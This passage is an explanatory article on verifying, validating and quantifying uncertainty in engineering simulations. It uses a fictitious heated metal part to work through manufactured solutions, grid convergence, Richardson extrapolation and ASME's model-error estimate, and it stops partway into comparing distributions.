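# Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification of simulation models

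## What does it mean to verify and validate a simulation?

Engineers verify a simulation by checking that the computer model solves its equations correctly and accurately enough. They validate it by measuring how well the model represents the real system for its intended use, which requires data from that system or a similar one. In uncertainty quantification, they estimate how far the output could still be wrong, and from which causes. The aim of all three, together called VVUQ, is credibility, which is the degree of trust in a model's results that the evidence justifies for a stated use.

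Verification and validation are most needed where nobody can run the real test. Oberkampf and Trucano (2002), in *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (the simulation of flowing gases and liquids), mention the failure of a full-scale reactor containment building, a fire spreading through a high-rise office block, and a nuclear weapon in a transport accident. A wrong simulation used in place of a test of the containment building could do far more harm than one in a journal article.

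### From a real system to a decision

In a fictitious example, a burner heats one face of a flat metal part 9 centimetres thick with a steady 200 kilowatts per square metre, while cooling water keeps the other face at 300 K, roughly room temperature. The part fails if any point in it gets hotter than 780 K. The decision whether to put it into service depends on its peak temperature, so that is the *quantity of interest*.

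An analyst begins by replacing the part with a mathematical model. She assumes that heat flows straight through from the hot face to the cold one, that the temperatures have settled, and that the metal conducts heat equally well whether it is hot or cold. The hot face is then the hottest place, and its temperature is

peak temperature = 300 + qL/k

where q is the heat flowing in per square metre, L the thickness and k the conductivity. A laboratory measured the conductivity at room temperature and got 40 watts per metre per kelvin. So the model gives 300 + 200,000 × 0.09 / 40 = 750 K, which is 30 K under the limit.

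Two kinds of error can already be present. The first is model-form error, which remains even with the best parameters and an exact solution because the equation omits or misstates something. Some simplification is deliberate. For example, *Standardizing Computational Models* (2023), a trade-magazine article in Machine Design by two standards staff, describes an aircraft wing reduced to a tapered beam fixed at one end. The second is error in the numbers that go into the equation. *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a set of teaching slides from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), lists geometry, loads, starting conditions and thermal conductivity among typical inputs, and warns that some inputs are only approximate and others may be impossible to measure.

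For a flat slab, the analyst can write the solution in one line. Real parts have corners, holes and bolts, so she needs a program to solve the equation for them. The program divides the metal into small pieces and replaces the equation's smooth derivatives with differences between neighbouring pieces. The US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) calls the result the computational model, to distinguish it from the mathematical model. Both the approximation and any programming mistakes introduce error.

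Then she runs the program once, on a particular grid with particular settings. If the grid is too coarse or the solver stops iterating too early, the answer shifts. ASME also includes rounding in the computer's arithmetic among the errors at this step and, for programs that draw random numbers, the error from drawing too few. A typing mistake in the input file can also change the answer.

The last step, which is easy to overlook, is using the output to make a decision. An engineer reads 750, compares it with 780, and signs off on the part. That decision can be wrong even if the simulation ran perfectly, because the 750 may come with no estimate of how far off it could be, or the part may meet conditions in service that nobody checked.

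### Different checks need different evidence

Verification has two parts. *Code verification* looks for mistakes in the program and its algorithms, usually by running it on problems with known answers, such as the slab, where the answer is 750 K. *Solution verification* estimates the numerical error in one particular run, where the exact answer is unknown, often by repeating the run on finer grids to see how much the output changes.

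Verification needs no measurements, so one could verify even a program that simulates a universe in which heat flows from cold to hot. Oberkampf and Trucano describe verification as primarily a matter of mathematics and validation as primarily a matter of physics. Mathematics alone can't establish how a particular alloy conducts heat at 800 K; someone has to measure it. Neither kind of evidence is ever complete because, as they point out, nobody can prove a complex code free of errors, and experiments can disprove a physical model but can't prove it correct.

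*Calibration* means adjusting a model's parameters until its output fits measured data. People confuse it with validation because both use measurements. The NPARC Alliance's *Glossary of Verification and Validation Terms* says the purpose of calibration is to improve agreement with data rather than to assess error, and that it may make the code less general. An analyst can't validate a model with the same data she used to calibrate it, because she chose the parameters to fit those data.

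The National Research Council illustrates the difference with a bowling ball and a 60-metre tower. The task is to predict how long the ball would take to fall 100 metres. The model includes only gravity, and the committee pretends to know only that gravitational acceleration is between 8 and 12 metres per second squared. The committee calibrates the model by using drops from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres to narrow that range. It leaves the 60-metre drop out of the calibration and then compares it with the model's prediction. The two agree well, which is evidence for the model because the prediction could have been wrong.

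The definitions of "verification" and "validation" took decades to develop and are still not fully settled. Operations researchers, who model things like factories, markets and wars, were the first to argue about them. *History of Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent and Balci, 2017) dates the early era of the subject up to 1970. The Society for Computer Simulation published the first definitions in 1979. The IEEE, the electrical engineers' association, defined both words as checks that software meets its requirements. Software engineers still use them that way, so two colleagues on one project can mean different things by "validated". The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) then gave the words their present engineering sense in its *Guide for the Verification and Validation of Computational Fluid Dynamics Simulations* (1998), which took its definition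 of validation verbatim from the US Department of Defense. *Development and Use of Engineering Standards for Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Lee, Ghia and colleagues, 2016) calls the guide the first engineering standards document on verifying and validating simulations. ASME formed a committee in 2001 and published its *Guide for Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics* in 2006. NASA also has its own standard. As ASME added subcommittees, it increasingly needed a shared vocabulary. Its *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2022) provides one, though each subcommittee may adapt the terms to its own needs.

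### Right solution, wrong equation

Suppose the team builds the metal part and tests it at the full 200 kilowatts, and the sensor on the hot face reads 800 K. We ignore measurement error for now.

The program returns 750 K, exactly what the equation gives, so it would pass any verification test. The error comes from assuming that the metal conducts equally well at every temperature. Its conductivity falls by 1.6 for every 100 K of heating, from 40 at the cold face to 32 at the hot one. With the average value of 36, the temperature rise across the metal is 200,000 × 0.09 / 36 = 500 K instead of 450 K, so the hot face reaches 800 K. The verified model is invalid for this decision because using it would lead engineers to approve a part that runs 20 K over its limit. A finer grid wouldn't help, because the equation's solution would still be 750 K.

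Suppose a second team solves the same flawed equation with a program that has a bug. The program divides the slab into nine layers, each 1 centimetre thick, and the temperature should rise by 50 K across each layer. But the loop runs once too often and adds a tenth layer that doesn't exist. The total rise is therefore 500 K instead of 450 K, and the program prints 800 K, which matches the test to the nearest kelvin.

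This team has made two mistakes that cancel out. Ignoring the fall in conductivity makes the answer 50 K too low, and the phantom layer makes it 50 K too high. If the team checked its work only against the experiment, it would find agreement and miss both mistakes. Oberkampf and Trucano warn that errors can cancel like this and "give the appearance of a validated solution", which is why they treat verification as the first step of validation.

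More tests would raise suspicion, as the made-up figures below show.

| Heat flux (kW per m²) | Equation solved correctly | Program with the extra layer | Real part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 390 K | 400 K | 392 K |
| 100 | 525 K | 550 K | 536 K |
| 200 | 750 K | 800 K | 800 K |

The buggy program calculates the right temperature at 200 kilowatts but one that is too high at the lower fluxes. An easier way to catch the bug is to change the grid. With ninety layers of 1 millimetre, each layer accounts for 5 K, so the superfluous one adds only 5 K and the program prints 755 K. The metal hasn't changed, so the 45 K shift caused by using thinner layers is a numerical problem.

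Calibration can hide the same problem. If the first team lowers the conductivity in its correct program from 40 to 36, it too gets 800 K. Its program then matches the nine-layer buggy program at every heat flux, because 40/36 = 10/9. No number of peak temperature measurements could distinguish the bug from the adjusted parameter, but a comparison with the known solution of the equation does so immediately.

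### Two kinds of uncertainty

ASME breaks uncertainty quantification into steps: describe the uncertainties, carry them through the model by running it many times with different inputs, and interpret the spread of results. Suppose the laboratory considers its room-temperature conductivity accurate to within 5 percent. The model then gives a peak temperature between 729 and 774 K, well within the allowed limit, but the real part reaches 800 K. The arithmetic is correct, but it covers only one source of error and omits the most important one. The National Research Council therefore asks for an account of all the sources together: uncertain inputs, variability in the real system, numerical error and error in the model.

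Engineers also distinguish uncertainties by their source. *Aleatory uncertainty* is variability in the system itself, which more knowledge would not remove. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of knowledge, so learning more could reduce it. If the 5 percent is the variation in conductivity from one casting to the next, it is aleatory, and engineers could estimate the spread better with more measurements but not shrink it. If it is the uncertainty in a laboratory's measurement of a single piece of metal, it is epistemic, and a better instrument would reduce it.

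The distinction can greatly affect a decision. The National Research Council imagines a stockpile of weapons, each with a 10 percent chance of failing. In one version, manufacturing defects cause weapons to fail independently of one another. In the other, there is a 10 percent chance that the science behind the design is wrong, in which case they all fail. The chance that two given weapons both fail is 1 percent in the first version but 10 percent in the second. The chance that the whole stockpile fails is close to zero in the first and still 10 percent in the second.

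The council's committee uses ordinary probability for both kinds of uncertainty, though it acknowledges that many scientists are reluctant to do so. The boundary between the two isn't perfectly sharp. The National Academies' *Glossary of Terms Related to Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification* counts the toss of a die as aleatory even though someone with enough information could in principle predict it, so the label depends partly on what the analyst treats as knowable. Older texts may also use the terms differently. The AIAA guide reserves "uncertainty" for lack of knowledge and classes rounding, deliberate simplifications and programming mistakes as "error".

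### Validated for what, and where?

A claim that a model is validated is incomplete unless it states at least the model's *intended use*, meaning the question the model is to answer and the decision it is to inform. The AIAA guide's premise is that no fixed level of accuracy suits every simulation, and according to the AIAA committee, simulations for ordinary engineering work "only need to be useful, not perfect". For example, the slab model runs 50 K too cool at full heat. That error disqualifies the model if the temperature limit is 780 K, but the model would still lead to the right decision if the limit were 900 K.

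The quantity of interest matters just as much. The National Research Council notes that a model may predict the maximum stress in a component with much less certainty than the average stress. In the slab example, all the heat that enters one face in steady conditions leaves by the other, whatever the conductivity. The model therefore predicts exactly how much heat the cooling water must carry away, even though it gets the peak temperature wrong.

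Sources disagree somewhat on whether validation includes deciding if a model is accurate enough. The National Research Council describes validation, mathematically, as assessing whether the true quantity lies within a tolerance of the model's prediction, with the tolerance set by the intended use. Eça, Dowding and Roache (2022), explaining ASME's standard for fluid flow and heat transfer, treat validation as estimating the model's error and explicitly not as a pass/fail exercise. The second definition seems more useful because an engineer with a different tolerance can reuse an error estimate of 50 K, but not a bare "pass".

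The sentence also needs a range of conditions. The *validation domain* is the range in which the model has been shown to agree acceptably with data, and the *application domain* is the range in which people will rely on its predictions. Suppose the team had tested the part only at 40 and 100 kilowatts. The model's errors would have been 2 K and 11 K, well within the 30 K tolerance for the decision, and the team could justifiably have called it validated for those heat fluxes. But the part will operate at 200 kilowatts, outside that validation domain. The domains can also differ in conditions other than heat flux. The falling-ball model, for example, leaves out air friction, which hardly affects a bowling ball at these speeds but, as the council's committee notes, would affect a basketball.

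The AIAA guide restricts the word "prediction" to conditions for which nobody has validated the model. It treats verification and validation results as "historical statements", meaning reproducible evidence that a model reached a given accuracy on specified problems in the past. These results don't directly establish its accuracy on the next problem. According to the NPARC Alliance, the best an engineer can do to support a prediction is to cite the verification results and the most similar validation case. For the metal part, that case would be the test at 100 kilowatts, which gave a reassuring 11 K.

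## How do engineers show that a code solves its equations correctly?

*Discretisation* replaces the continuous metal with separate points a distance h apart. The equation for steady heat flow involves the second derivative of temperature, which measures how sharply the temperature curve bends. The program estimates this derivative at each point by adding the temperatures at the points to the left and right, subtracting twice the temperature at the point itself, and dividing by h². A Taylor expansion shows that this estimate is off by about h²/12 times the fourth derivative of temperature. Halving the spacing therefore cuts the error in the estimate to about a quarter, and the error in the computed temperatures should fall at the same rate.

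More generally, once the grid is fine enough,

error ≈ C × hᵖ

where C depends on the problem and p is the *order of accuracy*. Roy (2004), in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, distinguishes the formal order, which comes from the algebra of the method, from the observed order, which comes from the program's output. An analyst who knows the exact answer needs only two runs to measure the observed order. She divides the coarse grid's error by the fine grid's error and computes

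p = ln(ratio of errors) / ln(ratio of spacings)

An error that falls by a factor of four when h halves gives ln 4 / ln 2 = 2.

Roy recommends comparing the two orders as the acceptance test for a code, because this is stricter than checking only whether the error shrinks. The program with the phantom layer would pass the easier check, because its error fell from 50 K to 5 K when the layers became ten times thinner. But that tenfold drop means order 1, and a second-order method would have cut the error a hundredfold, so the mismatch reveals the bug.

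### Choosing the answer first

Measuring an error requires an exact answer, and complicated equations have few of them. Those that exist usually come from simplified problems that don't test all of the code. Roy gives the example of a fluid between two parallel plates, one of which slides. The velocity changes linearly across the gap, so the second derivative that represents friction in the fluid is zero everywhere. The temperature in the flat slab also changes linearly, so its second derivative is zero too. A program that got this derivative wrong by a factor of two inside the metal would still return 750 K.

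Engineers can test a code with the *method of manufactured solutions*. Roache (2019), in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*, explains that the analyst picks the answer first and then alters the problem so that the answer is exactly right. He and Steinberg published the first systematic account of the method in 1984, and he recalls that even senior researchers misunderstood it, probably because it sounds circular.

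A case small enough to do by hand shows that it isn't. Take a slab of thickness 1 and conductivity 1, with a heat source s(x) inside it. The equation is

T″ + s = 0

An engineer could choose the solution T = x⁴. It equals 0 at the left face and 1 at the right face, so those are the boundary temperatures. Its second derivative is 12x², so the equation holds exactly if s = −12x². This describes a metal that loses heat from its interior, and loses more towards the right, but no such metal needs to exist.

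Now run the program with h = 1/2. The only unknown is the temperature in the middle, and the program solves

(0 − 2T + 1) / (1/4) = 12 × (1/2)² = 3

which gives T = 0.125. The exact value is (1/2)⁴ = 0.0625, so the error is 0.0625. With h = 1/4 there are three unknowns, and solving the three equations gives 0.078125 in the middle, an error of 0.015625. That is exactly a quarter of the previous error, so the observed order is 2, as the theory predicts.

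Suppose instead that the programmer had typed 2h² where the formula has h², or had the program read the heat source from the next grid point to the right. The manufactured solution reveals both mistakes, but the flat slab would reveal neither, because its temperature line is straight and it has no internal source. The table gives the error in the middle of the slab.

| Spacing h | Correct program | Divides by 2h² | Reads the source one point off |
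|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.0625 | −0.3125 | −1.0625 |
| 1/4 | 0.0156 | −0.4063 | −0.4531 |
| 1/8 | 0.0039 | −0.4297 | −0.2070 |
| 1/16 | 0.0010 | −0.4355 | −0.0986 |

With the wrong divisor, the error settles near −0.44 however fine the grid gets. With the misplaced source, the error approaches zero but only roughly halves at each step. The last two rows give an observed order of 1.07.

The steps are the same for real codes, but the algebra is much longer. Roy describes a test on the equations for frictionless gas flow, with sines and cosines for the density, velocities and pressure. He and his colleagues ran two codes on five grids, from 9 × 9 points to 129 × 129. Both codes should have been second order. The observed order settled at 2 for one code and slightly above 2 for the other, and Roy thought a finer grid would probably have resolved the discrepancy. He advises choosing smooth functions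 with no vanishing derivatives and keeping the terms of the equation at roughly similar sizes, so that a large term doesn't mask a mistake in a small one.

The method is very sensitive. According to Roache, using a cruder formula at a single boundary point can reduce the whole solution to first-order accuracy, even though it barely changes the size of the error. He also describes a radiation code in which the method exposed mistakes in the input routines and in some boundary data. Some of that code's results were second order, although an earlier one-dimensional analysis had suggested third.

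The method of manufactured solutions also takes work, because the analyst must be able to add arbitrary source terms to the program and needs new ones for each option that changes the equations. Rider, another verification specialist, objects that these terms are difficult to derive and prone to error themselves. Roache agrees that this is a burden but thinks the traditional collection of simple test problems is often more work and finds fewer errors. In his view, once a code passes a sufficiently complicated manufactured problem, its verification for that set of options is complete, as a proof is. He warns users not to assume that suppliers of commercial, open-source or government codes have done any such verification, although the main techniques are decades old.

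### The planted errors

*Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (Salari and Knupp, 2000) describes a blind test of the method at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. Salari had written and verified a program for fluid flow. Knupp deliberately put mistakes into it, and Salari then used manufactured solutions to look for them.

Roache reports 21 cases, including one placebo in which Knupp had changed nothing. Ten cases contained coding errors that would make the answers less accurate, and Salari caught all ten, along with several less serious mistakes. Some cases involved problems outside the solution itself, such as a wrong time step or an error in processing the output. Salari missed several "formal" mistakes, which don't affect how fast the error shrinks.

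Those misses were expected. A bug that makes the solver take twice as many iterations to reach the right answer doesn't change the answer. Roy adds that the method generally can't find mistakes that affect only a program's robustness, such as how readily it crashes. It also can't find a mistake in a term that the chosen solution doesn't test. Roache gives the example of a solution that adds a function of x to a function of y, which makes every mixed derivative zero.

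Finding all ten errors is a strong result, but it comes from one code, and someone who knew the method well chose the errors. It also doesn't measure how many such errors ordinary scientific programs contain.

### Nine programs, one dataset

In an experiment run between 1990 and 1994 and reported in *The T-Experiments*, Hatton (1997) used software to scan about 3.3 million lines of Fortran and 1.9 million lines of C, all in regular use, for misuses of the language that could cause failures. He found about one serious fault in every 86 executable lines of Fortran and one in every 205 lines of C, although his conclusions give a higher rate for C, about 8 per thousand lines. A nuclear engineering package did so badly that he called it "a very expensive random number generator". These results are now mainly of historical interest.

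A fault of this kind may never alter a result, so a parallel experiment compared results. Oil companies use seismic data to decide where to drill, and because they compete, they had written their processing software independently. Hatton and a colleague, Roberts, gave nine of these packages the same data and the same settings, specified in a 46-page document, and compared the outputs after each of 14 published algorithms. The packages agreed to about six significant figures after reading the data from tape, but only to about one by the end. Disagreement grew by around 1 percent for every 4,000 lines of code, according to the original 1994 paper, whose abstract appears in It Will Never Work in Theory's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021).

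Hatton blamed bugs, and the evidence supported him. Earlier work had shown that running one package on different computers and with different compilers gave results that agreed to four figures, so the hardware could explain only a little of the disagreement. Some outputs were shifted by one or two samples, a typical sign of a loop that runs once too often, like the one that produced the phantom layer. On several occasions the experimenters told developers about a discrepancy, and each time the developers found a fault and removed the discrepancy by fixing it. The disagreement mattered because the nine final images supported different geological interpretations, and drilling a well in the wrong place could waste 20 million dollars.

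The experiment can't show how wrong any one package was, however, because nobody knew the right answer. The software also dates from the early 1990s, so the results tell us little about the rate today. Agreement wouldn't have proved the packages correct either, because, as Roy warns, two codes that grew out of the same algorithm can share its mistakes. Getting independent codes to agree is still difficult. *Reproducible and replicable CFD* (2016) describes researchers' attempt to repeat one of their own fluid-flow studies with three other codes. They took three years and ran into a dozen ways for things to go wrong before they arrived at approximately the same findings.

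### How large is the error in this run?

For an example of solution verification, suppose the metal part has a bolt hole through it and sits in front of a weaker burner that delivers 40 kilowatts per square metre. The formula gives 390 K for a flat slab. The hole obstructs the heat, so the peak should be somewhat higher, but the analyst has no formula for how much. She runs the program on grids with spacings of 4, 2 and 1 millimetres and gets 432, 408 and 402 K.

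Before using these numbers, the engineer has to rule out rounding error and the error left by a solver that stops correcting its answer too soon. Roy recommends keeping both errors at least 100 times smaller than the discretisation error when measuring the order of accuracy. He also warns against stopping just because the latest correction was small, since the solver may have stalled. A better check is to put the current solution back into the program's equations and see how far they are from balancing. Roache describes the default stopping rules in commercial fluid-flow codes as often highly inadequate.

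If the error follows C × hᵖ, the unknown exact value disappears when she subtracts one result from another. The difference between the two coarser grids is 432 − 408 = 24 K. The difference between the two finer grids is 408 − 402 = 6 K. The ratio is 4, and since each grid halves the spacing,

p = ln(24/6) / ln 2 = 2

The observed order matches the formal one.

She can now estimate the exact solution by *Richardson extrapolation*, named after Lewis Fry Richardson, who used it in 1911 to improve his hand-calculated stresses for a masonry dam. At order 2, the error on the 2-millimetre grid is four times the error on the 1-millimetre grid. The 6 K between them is therefore three times the finer grid's error, which must be 2 K:

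extrapolated value = 402 + (402 − 408) / (2² − 1) = 400 K

The errors on the three grids are then 32, 8 and 2 K.

The difference between results on the last two grids can overstate or understate the error, though people sometimes report it as the error. Roy shows that a 5 percent difference implies an error of only 0.71 percent for a third-order method when the spacing halves, but 9.1 percent for a first-order method when the coarser spacing is 1.5 times the finer one.

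Roache proposed the *grid convergence index* in 1994 so that everyone would report such studies in the same way. It takes the extrapolated error and multiplies it by a safety factor:

index = 1.25 × |408 − 402| / (2² − 1) = 2.5 K

Roy writes the error band as a fraction of the fine-grid result, here 0.6 percent of 402 K. The safety factor widens this band because the true solution is as likely to lie above the extrapolated value as below it, so a band of 2 K around 402 K would contain the true solution only about half the time. Roache recommends a factor of 1.25 when three grids confirm the expected order. With only two grids, the analyst has to assume the order, and Roache recommends a factor of 3, which here would give 6 K.

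These factors rest more on experience than on theory. Roy cites two studies of fluid-flow problems, one of which used at least sixteen grids for every case. Both found that a factor of 1.25 worked well, at least on the finer grids, but Roy says specialists still disagreed about what factor would give 95 percent confidence. The 2.5 K covers only numerical error, so engineers must add the other uncertainties when they compare the 402 K with a measurement.

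### When the power law breaks down

The calculation assumes that the error shrinks like hᵖ, which may not be true on a coarse grid. At order 2, an 8-millimetre grid should give 528 K. Suppose it gave 450 K instead, because cells that size barely resolve the bolt hole. From the 8, 4 and 2-millimetre grids, the analyst would then calculate an order of −0.4 and an extrapolated value of 504 K, which is hotter than any of the three results. These values are obviously wrong, but with other numbers the same formula could produce a plausible order by luck. Roy says that far outside the range where the power law holds, no safety factor is sure to be large enough. The usual remedy is a finer grid, but halving the spacing in three dimensions requires eight times as many cells.

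The power law can fail near a shock wave on any grid, because the Taylor expansion behind it needs a smooth solution and the pressure jumps almost instantly across a shock. According to Roache, methods that are nominally second order fall to first order when there is such a jump. An abrupt rise that isn't a shock can have a similar effect. Roy and a colleague simulated air flowing over a sharp cone at eight times the speed of sound and estimated the error in the heat reaching its surface. The estimates shrank at the expected rate, from as much as 8 percent on the coarsest grid to about 0.5 percent on the finest, except where the flow turned turbulent and the heating rose sharply.

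In 2004, Roy called manufactured solutions with jumps an open research issue. By 2019, Roache could point to several working approaches, including one that splits the calculation into separate regions on either side of the jump.

In a chaotic flow, such as detailed turbulence, two runs that start almost identically soon diverge. Refining the grid is enough to make them diverge, so the temperature at a given point and moment never converges. Analysts compare long-term averages instead, but an average over a finite time has random error. If the 432, 408 and 402 K were averages, each uncertain by 2 K, the observed order could be anywhere from 1 to 3.8. In some turbulence models, the grid spacing also determines which eddies the program simulates and which it approximates, so refining the grid changes the equations being solved.

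Some models have no grid spacing that can be reduced to approach an exact solution. Examples include a simulation of shoppers who move around a store according to rules and a typical simulator learned from data. An analyst can still test such a program on cases with known answers, but there is no theoretical rate of convergence to check against.

Even in simulations that use a grid, refining it does not reduce some errors. A simulation of the air around a wing must have an outer boundary, and if that boundary is too close to the wing, the result is wrong on every grid. Roache recommends testing for this error separately by checking how much the result changes when the boundary is moved.

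### Putting an uncertainty on the estimate

Richardson's formula gives 400 K but doesn't indicate how accurate that value is. *Black Box Probabilistic Numerics* (2021) cites this gap as a reason to develop a statistical version. Oates, Karvonen and colleagues developed one in *Probabilistic Richardson Extrapolation* (2024) using a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over curves).

For the metal part, each curve would describe how the peak temperature depends on the grid spacing:

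T(h) = exact value + h² × e(h)

Richardson's method with two grids treats e as a constant. The method described here lets e vary smoothly with h, and how it varies doesn't need to be known in advance. It keeps the curves that pass through the computed results and finds their values at h = 0. The result is a normal distribution, which gives a best estimate and an interval around it. The method can also estimate the order of a complicated code from the runs when mathematicians can't work it out.

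The interval depends on how smooth the analyst assumes e to be. Oates and colleagues tested the method on a derivative whose exact value they knew, using five step sizes. The estimates were most accurate when they assumed more smoothness than the problem had. But under that assumption, as the steps got smaller, the true value was about three standard deviations from the estimate. They count this as calibrated because the ratio of the error to the standard deviation settles at a finite value, but an ordinary 95 percent interval extends only about two standard deviations and would have missed the true value. When they assumed less smoothness, the intervals were too wide. The method is better justified than a fixed factor of 1.25, but it doesn't guarantee that the interval contains the true value.

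The method was also applied to a model of a beating heart, which has both a time step and a grid spacing to refine. Extrapolating from coarse runs could give a more accurate answer than one fine run that takes similar computing time. This is useful because a single whole-heart simulation can take hundreds of processor hours, and fitting the model to a patient takes many simulations. Researchers therefore tend to run them all at one coarse setting, so their conclusions contain a discretisation error that no one has estimated.

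However, a whole-heart program has more than two such settings, including the tolerances at which its solvers stop. In *Sparse Probabilistic Richardson Extrapolation*, Oates, Howey and Karvonen (2026) calculate that the mathematical guarantees for the 2024 method require at least 64 runs with two settings and about 20 billion with four. The method had worked in practice with fewer runs than its guarantees required, but engineers would not want to rely on that with four settings.

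The new version by Oates and colleagues assumes that only a few terms matter in the formula linking the error to the settings. For example, if the output changed in a straight line with each of four settings, five suitably chosen runs would determine the five unknown numbers. Under this assumption, the number of runs needed typically grows like a power of the number of settings. All the simulators they examined had some such simple structure. But usually nobody can derive that structure in advance for a complicated program, so they treat it as a hypothesis to test against the runs.

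## How is a simulation compared with experiments?

The grid study of the metal part with the bolt hole gave a peak temperature of 402 K, with a numerical error band of 2.5 K. To learn how well the equation describes the metal, the team has to heat a real part and measure its temperature.

Comparing a simulation only with experiments on the finished product would be a poor test, because a disagreement could come from any of dozens of assumptions, and an agreement could come from errors that cancel, as they did in the program with the phantom layer.

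### From a bar of metal to the whole machine

Engineers therefore divide a system into levels, called the *validation hierarchy*, and compare the model with data at each one. Oberkampf and Trucano use four levels. A unit problem isolates one effect. For the metal part, it could be a plain bar of the alloy heated at one end, which tests only conduction. A benchmark case combines a couple of effects, such as conduction through a plate and around a bolt. A subsystem case might be the part mounted in its housing with the cooling water running. The top level is the complete machine.

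Data get scarcer towards the top, mostly because of cost. A laboratory can heat fifty bars in the time it takes to prepare one prototype, and for a reactor containment building there may be no full-scale test. The analyst also learns less from each test at the top. Roy, Lowe and colleagues (2024) explain in *The BeVERLI Hill Experiments for Smooth-Body Turbulent Flow Separation* that experimenters can measure most or all of the starting and boundary conditions in unit and benchmark tests, but know much less about them in a full system. For example, nobody may know how much heat reaches each face of the part inside a running machine.

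A model that matches experiments at the lower levels can still fail at the top, because effects interact. For example, heat might warp the housing and open a gap that weakens the cooling, which a test on a bar of metal wouldn't show. Even one or two tests at the upper levels are therefore valuable.

### What a validation experiment has to record

A validation experiment measures the accuracy of a model, whereas most engineering tests check whether a product works or explore some phenomenon. The experimenters therefore have to record everything an analyst needs to simulate the experiment. Suppose a technician heats a cooled metal part with a burner and records only that the burner was set to "high" and the part survived. An analyst would have to guess the heat flux, and could easily choose a value that made the model look accurate. In a validation experiment, the technician measures the heat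 flux, the coolant temperature, the dimensions of the tested part and the conductivity of its metal, and states an uncertainty for each.

Oberkampf and Smith devised a scale for judging how completely an experiment is documented. As Roy and colleagues describe it, assessors give a score from 0 to 3 to the information on each of six items: the facility, the instruments, the boundary and initial conditions, the material properties, the test conditions and the measurements. A 0 means little or no information, and a 3 means full details, including the assumptions and uncertainties.

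The conditions in a validation experiment can be imperfect as long as somebody has measured them. Wind-tunnel engineers usually correct their data to estimate what would happen in free flight. Roy and colleagues advise against this for validation, because the analyst can simulate the tunnel, including its walls.

A wind tunnel experiment at Virginia Tech, which measured air flowing over a smooth hill about 19 centimetres high, shows how much small details matter. Slightly misaligned wall panels disturbed the flow exactly where seven sensors measured the reference pressure. This shifted the pressure coefficients (pressures in dimensionless form) by about 0.015 in the empty tunnel. Because every pressure comparison uses the reference, the fault would have biased them all, so the team had to work out a correction.

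Averaging N repeated measurements shrinks random error by a factor of √N but doesn't reduce a constant bias. If the experiment can't be repeated in another facility, one of the best checks is to measure the same quantity with a different technique. Roy and colleagues measured air friction on the hill with a thin film of oil and also with lasers. The results agreed very closely where the measurements overlapped, which suggests that any bias was well below the stated uncertainty.

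The analyst should also commit to her prediction before she sees the data. She has many defensible choices to make, such as how well the bolt touches the metal around it. If she knows the sensor read 415 K, she will tend to re-examine those choices while the program gives 402 K and stop once it gives 414 K. She has then calibrated the model to the data, even if she didn't mean to. She can still run simulations beforehand to plan the experiment. Roy and colleagues call this crucial, because their early runs showed which boundary conditions they needed to measure and where the flow would separate from the surface.

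### Estimating the model's error

ASME's V&V 20, the standard for fluid flow and heat transfer, turns one such comparison into an estimate of the model's error. The simulation result S differs from the true value because of errors in the model, the numerical solution and the inputs. The measurement D differs from it because of measurement error. Subtracting D from S removes the unknown true value:

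E = S − D = model error + numerical error + input error − measurement error

The team knows E, which the standard calls the *comparison error*. It doesn't know the last three terms, but it can estimate how large each is likely to be and express this as a standard uncertainty, which is the size of one standard deviation. If the three are independent, they combine as the root of the sum of their squares:

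u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

The model error lies in the range E ± k × u_val, where E is the difference between the simulated and measured values and u_val is the *validation uncertainty*. Setting k = 2 gives roughly 95 percent confidence if the errors follow a normal distribution. A teaching module from ASME (2026) separates the same four sources of error.

Suppose the team heats the part with the bolt hole at 40 kilowatts per square metre and measures a peak of 415 K. It needs three uncertainties:

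- **Numerical, 1.25 K.** The grid convergence index was 2.5 K. The team assumes that this is a 95 percent band around a normally distributed error, so it spans two standard deviations on each side.
- **Input, 4 K.** If the laboratory's 5 percent for the conductivity is also a band of two standard deviations, it contributes about 2.5 K. A standard uncertainty of 3 percent in the heat flux contributes about 3 K, and together they come to 4 K.
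- **Measurement, 3 K.** This covers the sensor and its exact position.

The comparison error is 402 − 415 = −13 K, and the validation uncertainty is √(1.25² + 4² + 3²), or about 5.2 K. A band of two standard uncertainties puts the model error between about −23 and −3 K.

So the model probably predicts too low a temperature, which is dangerous for a part that fails when it overheats. In the flat slab, ignoring the fall in conductivity lowered the predicted temperature by only 2 K at this heat flux. That could explain an error near the low end of the range, but an error of 13 K would need another cause, such as poor contact around the bolt.

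The assumption about the grid index is debatable, but it has little effect on the total uncertainty here. If the numerical error were equally likely to fall anywhere within ±2.5 K, its standard uncertainty would be 1.4 K and the total would still round to 5.2 K. Even eliminating the numerical error would only lower the total to 5.0 K. Most of the uncertainty comes from the inputs, so the team could reduce it more by measuring the heat flux and conductivity better.

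### How a poor measurement flatters a model

Whether a model passes shouldn't depend only on whether the comparison error is smaller than the validation band. The model of the bolted part would fail by that rule, because its comparison error of 13 is larger than the validation band of 10.3.

If the team had used a much worse sensor, with a standard uncertainty of 12 K, and it had also read 415 K, the validation uncertainty would have risen to 12.7 K and the band to 25 K. The same model, with the same 13 K discrepancy, would then have passed. An analyst who wanted a pass would therefore have a reason to buy cheap sensors or exaggerate the uncertainty in her inputs.

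The estimate of the model error doesn't have this flaw. With the bad sensor, the estimated interval is about −38 to +12 K. It includes zero, but it also includes errors much larger than any in the interval obtained with the good sensor.

A sensible acceptance rule therefore starts with a tolerance based on the decision. The team sets this tolerance before the test and accepts the model only if the whole range fits within it. With the original decision's tolerance of 30 K, the good sensor's range of −23 to −3 K fits, but the bad sensor's doesn't. Under this rule, better measurements make a good model more likely to pass, and a model with a known error can still be accepted.

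### Comparing whole distributions

Testing one part gives one peak temperature, but a manufacturer makes many parts, and their castings vary. Suppose the team heats five parts and simulates each with its own measured conductivity. The simulated peak temperatures are 394, 398, 402, 406 and 410 K, and the measured ones are 399, 407, 415, 423 and 431 K.

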